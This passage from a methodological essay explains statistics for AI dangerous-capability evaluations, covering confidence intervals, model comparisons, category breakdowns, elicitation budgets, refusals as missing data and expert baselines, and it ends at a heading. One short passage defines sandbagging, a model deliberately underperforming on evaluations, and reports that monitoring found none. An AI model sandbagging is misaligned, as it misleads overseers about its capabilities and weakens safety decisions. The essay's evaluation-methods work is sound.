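where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S successes on n items, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Standard software calculates both in a line or two. On a test of 33 items, the length of Anthropic's private weapons test, the methods compare as follows:

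| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 33 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 10.4% | 0.1% to 10.3% |
| 3 of 33 | −0.7% to 18.9% | 3.1% to 23.6% | 3.3% to 23.7% |
| 17 of 33 | 34.5% to 68.6% | 35.2% to 67.5% | 35.1% to 67.6% |

The choice of method hardly matters for scores near 50%, and on the VCT it would move the ends of the interval by about a tenth of a point. It matters most for scores close to 0% or 100%. Developers who want to show that a model lacks an ability will often report scores close to 0%, so they have the most reason to avoid the usual formula.

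If a model fails every item, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 divided by the number of items. For 33 items, that limit is about 9%. More exactly, if the true rate is r, the chance of failing all 33 items is (1 − r)³³, which falls to 5% when r is 8.7%. (The table's limits are a little higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.) To bring the limit down to 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 items with no successes.

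Repeating the same items doesn't lower the limit on the share of other items the model could do. Three runs of the 33 items with no successes give 99 failures, but from the same 33 items, so the limit stays near 9%. Similarly, an evaluator who averages several runs of a small test can put the average score into the Wilson formula with n as the number of items, not attempts. The interval will be somewhat too wide, which is safer than too narrow when claiming that a model lacks a capability.

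### Comparing two models

Developers often claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, or only slightly more. The uncertainty that matters is then that of the difference between two scores. If the models took different tests, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the models' own standard errors. If they took the same test, hard items tend to be hard for both, and much of the error cancels out. Miller's formula for this paired comparison is

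√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is now the correlation between the two models' scores on each item.

OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the VCT, eight points below GPT-5.5 under the same select-all rule. With the upper-bound standard errors and no correlation, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.3 to 15.7 points, so it barely excludes zero. With a correlation of 0.5, it runs from 2.6 to 13.4 points, which is much stronger evidence of an improvement. An outsider can't know which interval is right. Since the correlation is very likely positive, a gap that passes the unpaired test is convincing, but one that fails it might still be real.

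Two models' scores on the same test aren't enough to tell whether the gap between them could be chance, because the standard error of the difference also depends on how many items one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 items right and another gets 50. If the first succeeds on 13 items that the second fails, and the second on 3 that the first fails, the standard error is 3.9 points and the ten-point gap is more than twice that. If those numbers are 35 and 25, the standard error is 7.7 points and the gap could well be chance.

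Because SecureBio publishes only overall statistics, outsiders can't compare the models' results item by item. The evaluator has to make that comparison and publish the standard error of the difference. For a pass/fail test with one run per model, it would be just as useful to publish how many items each model passed that the other failed. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual paired intervals were also far too narrow for small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian version that accounts for the pairing.

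If an evaluator finds no significant difference, readers also need to know how large a difference the test could have detected. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. To detect a true difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / d²

items, where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' long-run success rates and the other terms allow for run-to-run variation in each model. In Miller's example, the models have no run-to-run variation, evenly spread success rates and a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator wants to detect a three-point difference. Miller's answer is 969 items, but it contains a slip. Those assumptions make V equal to 1/12, not 1/9, and the answer should be 727.

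Most withheld tests are far smaller. If other models are as consistent as GPT-5.5 appears to be, and their item scores correlate at 0.5, ten runs of the VCT can reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, and ten runs of World Class Biology a difference of about 13. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on World Class Biology was only nine points, and on these assumptions a true gain of that size would be statistically significant a little under half the time.

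### Averages, maximums and best-of-N scores

Some developers report the highest score from several runs instead of the average. The highest score tends to rise with the number of runs, even if the model stays the same. With ten runs, it is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For GPT-5.5, that would add about 1.5 points on the VCT and 3 on World Class Biology, if SecureBio's ± is a standard error between runs. Trying several prompts or sets of tools and reporting the best result also inflates the score, because part of the best one's lead will be luck. A few new runs with the best-scoring set-up give a fair estimate. An inflated maximum errs on the side of caution in a rule-out claim, but it misleads when readers compare it with another model's average.

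In a best-of-N (pass@N) score, where one success in N attempts is enough, an item with success rate x counts as solved with probability 1 − (1 − x)^N. The score therefore depends on how success rates vary across items, as well as on their average. For a model that averages 50% on single attempts, the best-of-4 score is 94% if it has an even chance on every item, 80% if its success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 50% if it always solves half the items and never solves the rest.

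For two attempts, the best-of-N score is exactly p + W, so a reader who knows the standard error between runs can work it out. On the likeliest reading of the ± sign, GPT-5.5 would solve about 55% of the VCT with two attempts per item, only three points above its average. Larger values of N require the marks for each item. If the model made K attempts at an item and c succeeded, the evaluator can estimate the item's best-of-N result as

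1 − C(K − c, N) / C(K, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Making more than N attempts gives a steadier estimate. The overall score is still an average over items, so its combined standard error is the standard deviation of the item results divided by √n.

The formulas above don't apply to the F1 score, which Anthropic used for its file-cleaning task, because it combines two ratios and is not an average. For a single F1 score calculated over many right and wrong decisions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval and provide code for it.

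### Scores close to a threshold

A developer that wants to rule out an ability should compare the threshold with the top of the confidence interval, not with the score. For a 95% one-sided limit, the top is the score plus 1.645 standard errors. To rule an ability in, the developer needs the bottom of the interval to be above the threshold. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the test is inconclusive, and the developer should say so in the system card.

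Claude Opus 4 averaged 39.5% over ten runs on the 42 hard software tasks, against a threshold of 50%. If only those tasks matter, the standard error is at most 2.4 points and the model is clearly below the threshold. If they are a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, the standard error could be as high as 7.5 points, which would put the upper limit at 52%. If the model's success rates were spread fairly evenly across the tasks, the standard error would be about 5 points and the upper limit about 48%. Anthropic did not publish the standard deviation of the 42 task averages, which would have settled whether the upper limit is below the threshold.

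Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 runs of the file-cleaning task. The Wilson interval for its success rate is 21% to 47%, just above the 20% threshold, but this interval covers only the variation between runs of that one task.

Before running a test, developers can check whether it has a realistic chance of ruling out an ability. With n items and the upper-bound standard error, a model's true score must be about 1.24/√n below a threshold near 50% for the test to have an 80% chance of putting the upper limit below that threshold. With 42 items, that gap is about 19 points, and a gap of 10 points would require about 155 items.

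## Breaking a score down by category

A total score can hide the result that matters most. Often, most would-be attackers get stuck on the same kind of work, and a model that does that work well may be dangerous even if it fails most of the test.

Suppose a developer gives two models the same 96 biology questions, divided into four groups of 24. Experts have advised that novices can find background knowledge in textbooks but get stuck when an experiment fails, so the troubleshooting questions matter most.

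| Group | Items | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| Planning | 24 | 9 | 5 |
| Troubleshooting | 24 | 9 | 23 |
| Interpreting results | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 96 | 38 (39.6%) | 38 (39.6%) |

Model B gets 96% of the troubleshooting questions right and Model A gets 38%, though the models look equally capable from their totals alone. The Wilson intervals are 80% to 99% for Model B and 21% to 57% for Model A, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance.

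*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a test built around such bottlenecks, defined as stages of an attack that are significant hurdles for the attacker. To find them, the researchers analysed records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage. They then chose 50 withheld hacking challenges to match these bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them (22%), but its success rate ranged from 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities to 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection.

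### Choosing the groups

Developers can group items by stage of work, by skill or by hazard level. Grouping by stage shows most directly whether a model helps at the bottleneck, but someone first has to work out which stage that is.

Grouping by skill helps explain why a model fails. Agentic biology tasks require both biological knowledge and skill with software, and *Same Biology, Different Scores* finds that current benchmarks for such tasks do not separate the two by default. This matters for a rule-out claim because better tools might quickly fix a software problem. Skill groups can still mislead if their tasks differ in form. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that their model did better on operational security partly because those challenges depended less on long sequences of exact commands.

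Grouping questions by hazard level shows whether a model's general ability extends to the dangerous material. Grouping them by difficulty is less reliable. When NIST analysed 22 models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. The chemistry questions were also harder for the models than the physics or biology ones. A low score in one group may therefore reflect harder questions, and readers need other models' or experts' scores on the same group to tell whether it does.

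Whichever scheme developers choose, they should fix it before testing. A developer who has already seen the results can hide a worryingly high score in one group by merging it with a low-scoring group. If Model B's troubleshooting and planning questions formed a single group, for example, its score on that group would be an unremarkable 58%.

Each group also needs an item count and an interval. Rodriguez and colleagues give counts for their difficulty levels but only percentages for the skill groups. If every challenge belongs to exactly one skill group, only one set of whole numbers fits the published figures: 6 of 15, 1 of 16, 3 of 10 and 1 of 9. Readers shouldn't have to work out these counts themselves, and the calculation fails if some challenges count towards two groups.

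### The weights behind a total

A total score always depends on how the categories are weighted, even if the developer never chose any weights. A plain average weights each category by its share of the items. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is 78%, but the average of the two category scores is 65.5%. For tests of agents that operate computer applications, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the second method, averaging within each application first and then across applications.

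If group g has weight w_g, score p_g and standard error SE_g, and the weights add up to 1, the total is the sum of w_g × p_g. Its standard error is

√(Σ w_g² × SE_g²),

as long as the groups are independent. Suppose the developer in the invented example gives troubleshooting half the weight and the other groups a sixth each. Model A's total is then 39% and Model B's is 58%. This costs little precision, since for a model that scores about 50% in every group the interval grows only from ±10 points to ±11.5. But a developer who picks the weights after seeing the results has a lot of freedom to choose the total, so the weights also belong in the plan written before the test.

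A report that weights its categories should also give a reason for the weights. The Google DeepMind benchmark includes a set of weights for attack techniques based on how often attackers use them, although the headline 11 out of 50 is an unweighted count. Weighting by frequency is sensible for estimating how much a model could speed up ordinary crime, but poor for finding bottlenecks, since attackers may rarely use a technique because it is hard.

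### How small groups lose precision

SecureBio reports World Class Biology's 96 questions as a single score, which makes statistical sense because category scores would be less precise. For a score near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±10 points if the questions are treated as a sample. Four equal groups would have 24 questions each and intervals of about ±20 points. Two of those groups would have to differ by about 28 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Repeating the same questions would help very little, so SecureBio would need 384 questions to get every group back to ±10 points.

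Luettgau and colleagues say that, as a rule of thumb, conventional methods need at least 20 to 30 data points per group. A group of 24 passes, so the usual formula is roughly valid, but an interval of ±20 points may still be too wide to support a decision.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) breaks scores down into even smaller groups. It compares Code World Model, a coding model that anyone can download, with three other open models. For Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, it gives success rates by difficulty but not the number of challenges at each level. The percentages and totals imply 14 easy challenges, 18 medium and 8 hard. On the hard ones, three models scored 12.5% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0%. Meta suggests that gpt-oss-120b's tendency to give general advice instead of attempting the task may have contributed. It may have, but the gap is a single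 challenge, and the Wilson interval for 0 out of 8 extends to 32%.

A developer with a limited number of questions can put more of them in the groups that matter most. If 60 of the 96 questions in the invented test covered troubleshooting and the other groups had 12 each, the interval for troubleshooting would be about ±13 points. The other groups would have intervals of about ±28 points, which is tolerable if no decision depends on those groups' scores.

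### False alarms from many groups

The more groups a developer examines, the more likely it is that one will stand out by chance. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives the arithmetic for independent tests at the usual 5% level. If there are no real differences, eight tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 20 have a 64% chance. The false alarms can also be large. If a model's true success rate is 50% in each of ten groups of 24 items, its best group will typically score about 66%.

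The traditional remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This correction weakens the evidence in the Google DeepMind results that the model's skills were uneven. If the inferred counts are right, an exact test comparing the best group (6 of 15) with the worst (1 of 16) gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would normally count as significant. But four groups form six pairs, so the corrected threshold is about 0.008.

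Gelman and colleagues object that the correction also makes real differences harder to detect. In a dangerous-capability test, missing an ability is usually worse than raising a false alarm, which only requires a retest. A reasonable compromise is to name the critical group in advance and test it at the full 5% level. The developer can then treat surprising results in the other groups as leads to check with new items.

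### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating every group separately and assuming that all groups are the same. It moves each group's score towards the overall average, and moves imprecise scores further. In the simplest version, a group with score p and standard error s gets the estimate

(p/s² + m/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²),

where m is the overall average and t is the typical size of the true differences between groups. Suppose a group scores 70% with a standard error of 10 points, and the overall average is 50%. If true differences are typically 10 points, the estimate is 60%. If they are typically 5 points, it is 54%. A hierarchical model estimates t from the data, so it pools heavily only when the groups look alike.

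Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The largest estimated benefit was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and partial pooling reduced it to 11 points. They also simulated many such studies in which the schools truly differed only a little. Conventional analysis found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model.

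HiBayES applies the same idea to AI tests, with items nested in subdomains and subdomains in domains. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares HiBayES with three simpler methods. On an agentic test, HiBayES's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. Hierarchical models remain rare in AI evaluation. The choice of method can change the conclusion. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines how much of the variation in agents' results comes from particular models being good at particular tasks. One method puts the share at 40–57%, and a Bayesian hierarchical model puts it at 1–11%.

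Partial pooling has a serious drawback because it can hide the group that is the bottleneck. Gelman and colleagues point out that its simple form assumes nobody had a reason beforehand to expect one group to score higher than another. Developers often have such a reason, for instance if they removed hazardous material from the training data.

The model's starting assumptions, or priors, also strongly affect estimates for small groups. One of the HiBayES examples uses a prior that expects groups to be very similar. The prior had little effect there because the data covered thousands of questions. Applied to Model B in the invented example, the same prior would lower the troubleshooting score from 96% to between 50% and 60%. A prior ten times as wide would leave it near 90%. Developers who publish pooled estimates should therefore state the prior and include the raw counts. For a rule-out claim,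 they should also estimate the critical group separately.

### How Meta and SecureBio break down their results

For Code World Model, Meta arranges its chemical and biological tests in a grid. The rows are two skills, knowledge and experimental design. The columns are public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities, and private tests of high-risk abilities, meaning work that applies directly to harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. The grid makes it easy to see that Meta has no private dual-use test of experimental design. However, it lists two of SecureBio's tests under knowledge, while the text discusses them under experimental design.

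Each test has its own score, usually with the number of questions. The intervals account for both the choice of questions and the variation between runs. Meta also lists 200 questions for SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 100 for its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, counts that SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 omits. If SecureBio used the same versions, GPT-5.5's combined standard errors on these tests are at most about 3.5 and 4.8 points, respectively.

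Meta gives no subtotals or weights. It bases its conclusion on comparing Code World Model with the other open models one test at a time, which is a sound but limited method. Comparing scores between columns would be unsound because the tests can differ in what they count as a correct response. For example, Code World Model scored 69.5% on one high-risk test, which asked for one answer per question. It scored 23.8% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which is in the dual-use column and required every correct answer.

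Meta also had the material for a more useful breakdown. Experts built its private knowledge test around three phases of an attacker's work: acquiring an agent, producing it and processing it. Meta reports the results by answer format instead, with 200 single-answer questions and 100 multiple-answer ones. The gap between those two scores probably says more about the formats than about the model. If the phases were about equal in size, each would have had roughly 100 questions and an interval of about ±10 points. (Whether publishing scores by phase would help an attacker is a separate question.)

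SecureBio reports separate results for the one planning task and eight execution tasks in ABLE, its protein-design test, and gives no total. Readers can see where in the workflow a model struggles, and SecureBio doesn't have to justify weighting some tasks more than others. An average would be hard to interpret because some tasks are marked with a rubric and others require a match with a reference answer. But each category contains only one task, and GPT-5.5's frequent refusals left few usable runs on most tasks.

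Separate scores are particularly useful when tasks are steps in a longer process. A model with an independent 90% chance of success at each of nine steps would complete all nine only 39% of the time. A model that always succeeded at eight steps and always failed at the ninth would average 89% and never complete the process alone. An attacker who could already do the ninth step could use the second model for the other eight, but readers couldn't tell this from its average or completion rate.

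## Describing the effort to draw out the model's best performance

Item counts, intervals and category scores describe how a model performed in one set-up, and a better set-up might have brought out more. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers may not be able to tell whether a low score comes from the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards. An attacker will also fail if the model lacks the ability, but one who works harder than the evaluator may succeed if the ability was there and the evaluator didn't bring it out. The strength of a safety claim based on a low score therefore depends on how the evaluator's effort compares with the effort an attacker could make.

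Small mistakes can lower a model's score. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench, the model reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made simple errors with its tools, such as submitting a Python script with the wrong indentation. A person working with the model could fix that in seconds, so such a failure is weak evidence that the model couldn't help them.

A change in the test software can also reorder models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an update to the company's version of the Virology Capabilities Test that lets newer models use their thinking and effort settings. With the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but they are larger than the 0.01 that separates Mythos 5.1 from Mythos 5 on the new version.

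A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a larger budget would not fix that. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no sandbagging.

### What to report

Evaluators can use the UK AI Security Institute's July 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments alongside STREAM's three elicitation criteria. McCaslin and colleagues cite the institute's guidelines as one of several proposals that each cover part of the evaluation process. In practice, a reader needs about nine details of the elicitation effort.

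| Detail | What to state | What a reader may get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact checkpoint, and how it differs from the released model | Credits the public model with another version's score |
| Safeguards | Whether filters were on, and whether the model had its trained refusals | Takes a refusal for inability |
| Prompts | The kind of instructions and examples, and which model the evaluator wrote them for | Misses that a prompt suits an older model better |
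| Tools | Software, databases, internet access and hardware | Takes a missing tool for a missing skill |
| Sampling settings | Reasoning effort, temperature and maximum answer length | Takes a low-effort score for the model's best |
| Limits | Tokens and time per attempt, and how many attempts hit a limit | Takes an interrupted attempt for a failed one |
| Attempts | The number per item, and how the evaluator combined them | Compares an average with a best-of-N score |
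| Further training | Any fine-tuning for the test, or a statement that there was none | Assumes the score covers what a trained version could do |
| Staff hours | Time that people spent improving the set-up, and their experience | Takes a quick trial for a thorough one |

Most of these take only a few words to report. Some prompts and methods may be too sensitive to publish in full, but a token limit rarely is. Staff hours are worth including because much elicitation is trial and error. If a developer's engineers spend three weeks improving the set-up for a coding test and an afternoon on the set-up for a weapons test, the coding score will probably be closer to the model's best than the weapons score. Fine-tuning matters most for models that anyone can download, since an attacker can train those further.

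A report can easily misstate which model version produced a score. In its summary of findings, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations in that part of the card on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals lowered the results of the red-teaming, the uplift trials and some of the automated tests. The longer account is probably correct. Naming the version next to each score would have avoided the contradiction.

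Evaluators can also show how much a part of the set-up matters by testing the model with and without it. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol inside and outside Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent. The model scored about 68% on World Class Biology either way, so Codex seems to have made little difference on that test. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best out of the model, while SecureBio kept control of the method. This division of labour is sensible because the developer knows the model best but benefits from a low score.

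Anthropic did something similar, on a larger scale, with a test of whether a model can predict which altered virus shells will assemble correctly. The viruses are harmless and used in gene therapy. Each model made eight attempts in each of five conditions, with two million tokens, 24 hours of tool use and a specified type of graphics processor (GPU) per attempt. In one condition the model had only its own reasoning. In the others it had either a ready-made protein model or data to train one. Mythos 5.1 scored highest of all the models tested when it relied on reasoning alone, but slightly lower than Opus 5 in two of the conditions with training data. Reporting only one condition would have given readers a less accurate picture of how the two models compare.

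### Plotting scores against computing budget

Scores at several token budgets show whether a larger budget would have helped the model, which a score at one budget cannot show. The evaluator runs the same items in the same set-up with, for example, 250,000, 500,000 and one million tokens per attempt, then plots the scores against the budget on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling takes up the same width.

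Digital Applied (2026) reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard programming tasks, Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at its lowest effort setting and 30.9% at its highest. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every setting. A reader who saw only the lowest-effort scores would have underestimated Fable 5's best score by almost a factor of three, but would have been about right on GPT-5.5's.

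Fable 5 scored 29.3% at the "xhigh" setting, only 1.6 points below its score at "max". This suggests that its score was levelling off, but the labels don't specify how many tokens the model used. The step from "xhigh" to "max" could be a small increase or a tenfold one, so evaluators should also publish the average number of tokens used at each setting.

That average also helps interpret a curve that is flat from the start, since the model may lack the ability or may be stopping early. If an evaluator doubles the token limit and the model uses no more tokens than before, the test provides no evidence about what the model could do with a larger budget.

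A curve that is still rising at its right-hand end has not reached the model's best score, and the last point is only a lower bound. If the score rises by s points with each doubling and is g points below the level of concern, the budget would have to grow by a factor of

2^(g/s)

to reach that level, provided the trend continues. Suppose a model scores 24% with 250,000 tokens, 30% with 500,000 and 36% with one million, and the level of concern is 60%. The gap is 24 points, or four more doublings, so the model would need about 16 million tokens. At $50 per million tokens, that comes to $800 per attempt, which is little money for anyone planning a serious attack. The developer could not rule out the ability from these results.

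The trend may not continue, because a curve can level off, or jump when the budget becomes large enough for the model to finish a step it had been unable to complete. Running the test at 16 million tokens is therefore better than guessing. If that costs too much, the evaluator can run a random sample of the items at the larger budget.

Small tests can make a rising curve look flat. Suppose that doubling the budget on a 100-item test lets a model solve eight items it had failed, but it also fails five that it had solved. The gain is three percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6, so the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +10. The curve could have stopped rising or could still be rising steeply. A developer who reports a plateau should give the interval for the gain from the last doubling.

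Evaluators who can test a model under only one token or time limit can still report how many attempts reached it. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and runs out of tokens or time in another 25%, a higher limit could raise its score to as much as 55%. If no attempt came near the limit, raising it would probably change little.

### The budget for Claude Mythos 5.1's RNA task

In its September 2026 card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of a threshold it calls CB-2. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. One automated test relevant to CB-2 comes from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed experiment, and must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score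 as high as possible.

Dyno had already given the task to 57 people with expertise in both biology and machine learning, and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts, each with a limit of one million tokens and two hours of tool use, and access to a GPU.

A group of outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but thought that this budget might have been too small to bring out the model's best performance. They priced a million tokens at $50, put the pay of comparable scientists at about $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had had two to ten times the model's resources. Their own figures give a larger gap:

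| Hourly pay | Two hours of work | Three hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $300, or 6 times the model's $50 | $450, or 9 times |
| $250 | $500, or 10 times | $750, or 15 times |

The range is therefore 6 to 15, not 2 to 10. The reviewers did not explain the difference. They may have allowed for people who finished early, since three hours was a maximum, but a twofold gap would mean that someone paid $150 an hour took only 40 minutes. They may also have added the cost of the GPU, though renting one for two hours would probably add only a few dollars.

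The $50 figure is also uncertain. IntuitionLabs gives Fable 5.1's list price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the reviewers' figure is right only if the limit covers output tokens alone. If it covers both, a full attempt would cost between $10 and $50, and the gap could be even wider.

Anthropic does not state which tokens count, but the choice affects how much work the budget allows as well as its price. An agent may reread the record of its work at every step. If those tokens count, rereading alone would use up a million tokens over 20 steps with a 50,000-token record. Dollar figures also date quickly, so a report should state the budget in tokens even if it also gives the cost. The price of $40 per million written tokens in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, dates from November 2026.

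Matching the model's budget to the people's pay makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that the budget was large enough to support a safety claim. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which would spend more than $50 or even $750. Running eight attempts, at a combined cost of up to $400, doesn't solve this problem because each attempt started afresh and couldn't build on the others.

Anthropic also ran the task with a larger budget of two million tokens and 24 hours of tool use, but in that version it gave each model eight reports on an older model's attempts, with their scores, and told it to improve on them. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra tokens, the extra time or the reports. Anthropic could separate these effects by adding a run with the larger budget and no reports. It could also show all the attempts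 in its main chart, which leaves out any that scored below the median person. Attempts that ran out of budget may well be among those.

Weak elicitation on this task would probably not overturn Anthropic's conclusion by itself. Mythos 5.1 already scored well. Its average on prediction was above the 90th percentile of the human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person. A larger budget might have lifted its average above the best person's score, which is Anthropic's higher benchmark for the task. But Anthropic treats success on the task as necessary for CB-2 and not sufficient. Its decision depended mostly on red-teaming, in which experts found that the model rarely had new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. (The reviewers were also concerned about how few experts took part.)

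Elicitation affects red-teaming as well. Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience using models. It found that better prompts and software partly corrected the weaknesses, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Readers would need to know who made that effort, and for how many hours, to judge how much the finding rules out.

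The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current limit. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, also places the new model below CB-2, partly because it differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1. If the RNA task did underestimate Mythos 5.1, this comparison could lead Anthropic to underestimate Opus 5.5 too.

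### Refusals as missing data

A refusal is a missing result, like a survey question left unanswered. Omitting missing results does little harm if they are missing for reasons unrelated to the score, but models tend to refuse the items that look most dangerous, which are often the ones that matter most.

Suppose a model refuses a share r of the items and scores a on the rest. Scoring refusals as zero gives (1 − r)a, and dropping them gives a. The score the model would have got without refusing could be anywhere from

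(1 − r)a to (1 − r)a + r,

depending on whether it would have failed or solved everything it refused. The width of this range is the refusal rate itself, and extra runs do not narrow it.

How refusals are scored can decide which of two models appears more capable. GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology (57.2% to 53.2%) depends on dropping the roughly 16% of questions that GPT-5.4 refused. If refusals count as zero, GPT-5.4 falls to about 48%, and GPT-5.5, which refused only 4.9%, is ahead. SecureBio does not state which method it used for GPT-5.5's 53.2%, but the order is the same either way. Without refusals, GPT-5.4 could have scored anywhere from 48% to 64%.

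The problem is far worse for Claude Opus 4 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, because it refused over 90% of the questions. If refusals were scored as zero, it could not score above 10% and would look harmless. With refusals dropped, it beat GPT-5.5's 64.7%. If it scored 70% on the tenth of the questions it answered, its score on the full test without refusals could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. Neither published figure could support a claim about what Opus 4 knows. SecureBio sensibly warns readers by fading the points on its charts for models that refused more than a quarter of a test and adding a warning sign for those that refused more than 90%.

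Scoring refusals as zero describes what an ordinary user would get from the model while its safeguards hold, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the model lacks an ability. A developer who makes that claim on that basis, and also argues that safeguards protect the public, is counting the safeguards twice, because both arguments fail if someone defeats them.

#### Refusals that still earn marks

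Refusals sometimes contain useful information, although the discussion so far has assumed they don't. GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of its attempts at ABC-Bench's DNA-screening task, but SecureBio found that it typically still submitted a partly correct answer. On ABLE, it also earned marks after refusing, sometimes by completing the task. Scoring every such attempt as zero understates what a user could learn from the model, and dropping the attempts hides the problem altogether.

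Readers can check whether refusals earned marks if a report gives both the score and the refusal rate. If refusals earned nothing, a model that refused a share r of its attempts could score at most 1 − r. GPT-5.5 scored above that limit on at least three of the nine ABLE tasks, so its refusals must have earned marks.

The same check can show that another model helped. According to R&D World, Fable 5 refused 20.9% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and scored 84.3%. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 88.0%. If refusals had counted as failures, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%. If it did as well as Mythos 5 on the attempts it didn't refuse, about 70% of the refused attempts must have succeeded.

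In the tests reported in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*, Claude Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused. The combined score may fairly describe a product that switches models after a refusal, but it does not measure either model alone. A report should therefore name any fallback model and state how many items it answered.

#### Testing a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model gives the most direct evidence of ability because it supplies most of the missing results, but evaluators still have to check that it is a good substitute for the released model. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier point in training, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses its experts found, such as overconfident plans, were worse in this version than in the released one, and writes that this modestly reduces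 its confidence in its assessment.

The developer can check this by giving both versions harmless questions of similar difficulty, which neither should refuse. If the helpful-only model does worse, it has probably lost some ability along with its refusals or lacks some of the later training, so its scores on the dangerous items may be too low. The developer can publish this comparison without revealing anything about the withheld test.

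Outside evaluators can test a helpful-only model only if the developer provides one. If it doesn't, they should publish the refusal rate and the scores under both methods, with the number of items used to calculate each. They should also separate complete refusals from partial ones and state how they scored the partial ones. SecureBio's distinction between refusals by the model and blocks by an outside filter is useful too, because a developer can switch off a filter for testing much more easily than it can remove a trained refusal.

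## Comparing the model with human experts

Even a score that reflects a model's full ability is hard to interpret on its own. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, which could look poor without that baseline. An expert baseline also stays fixed while models change.

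Google DeepMind's June 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published research. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favoured the model because it had to pick a single answer, while the experts had to select all the correct ones, which is harder. However, SecureBio also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in the harder format, where it scored 37.6%, still well above the experts' average.

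### What to report about the experts

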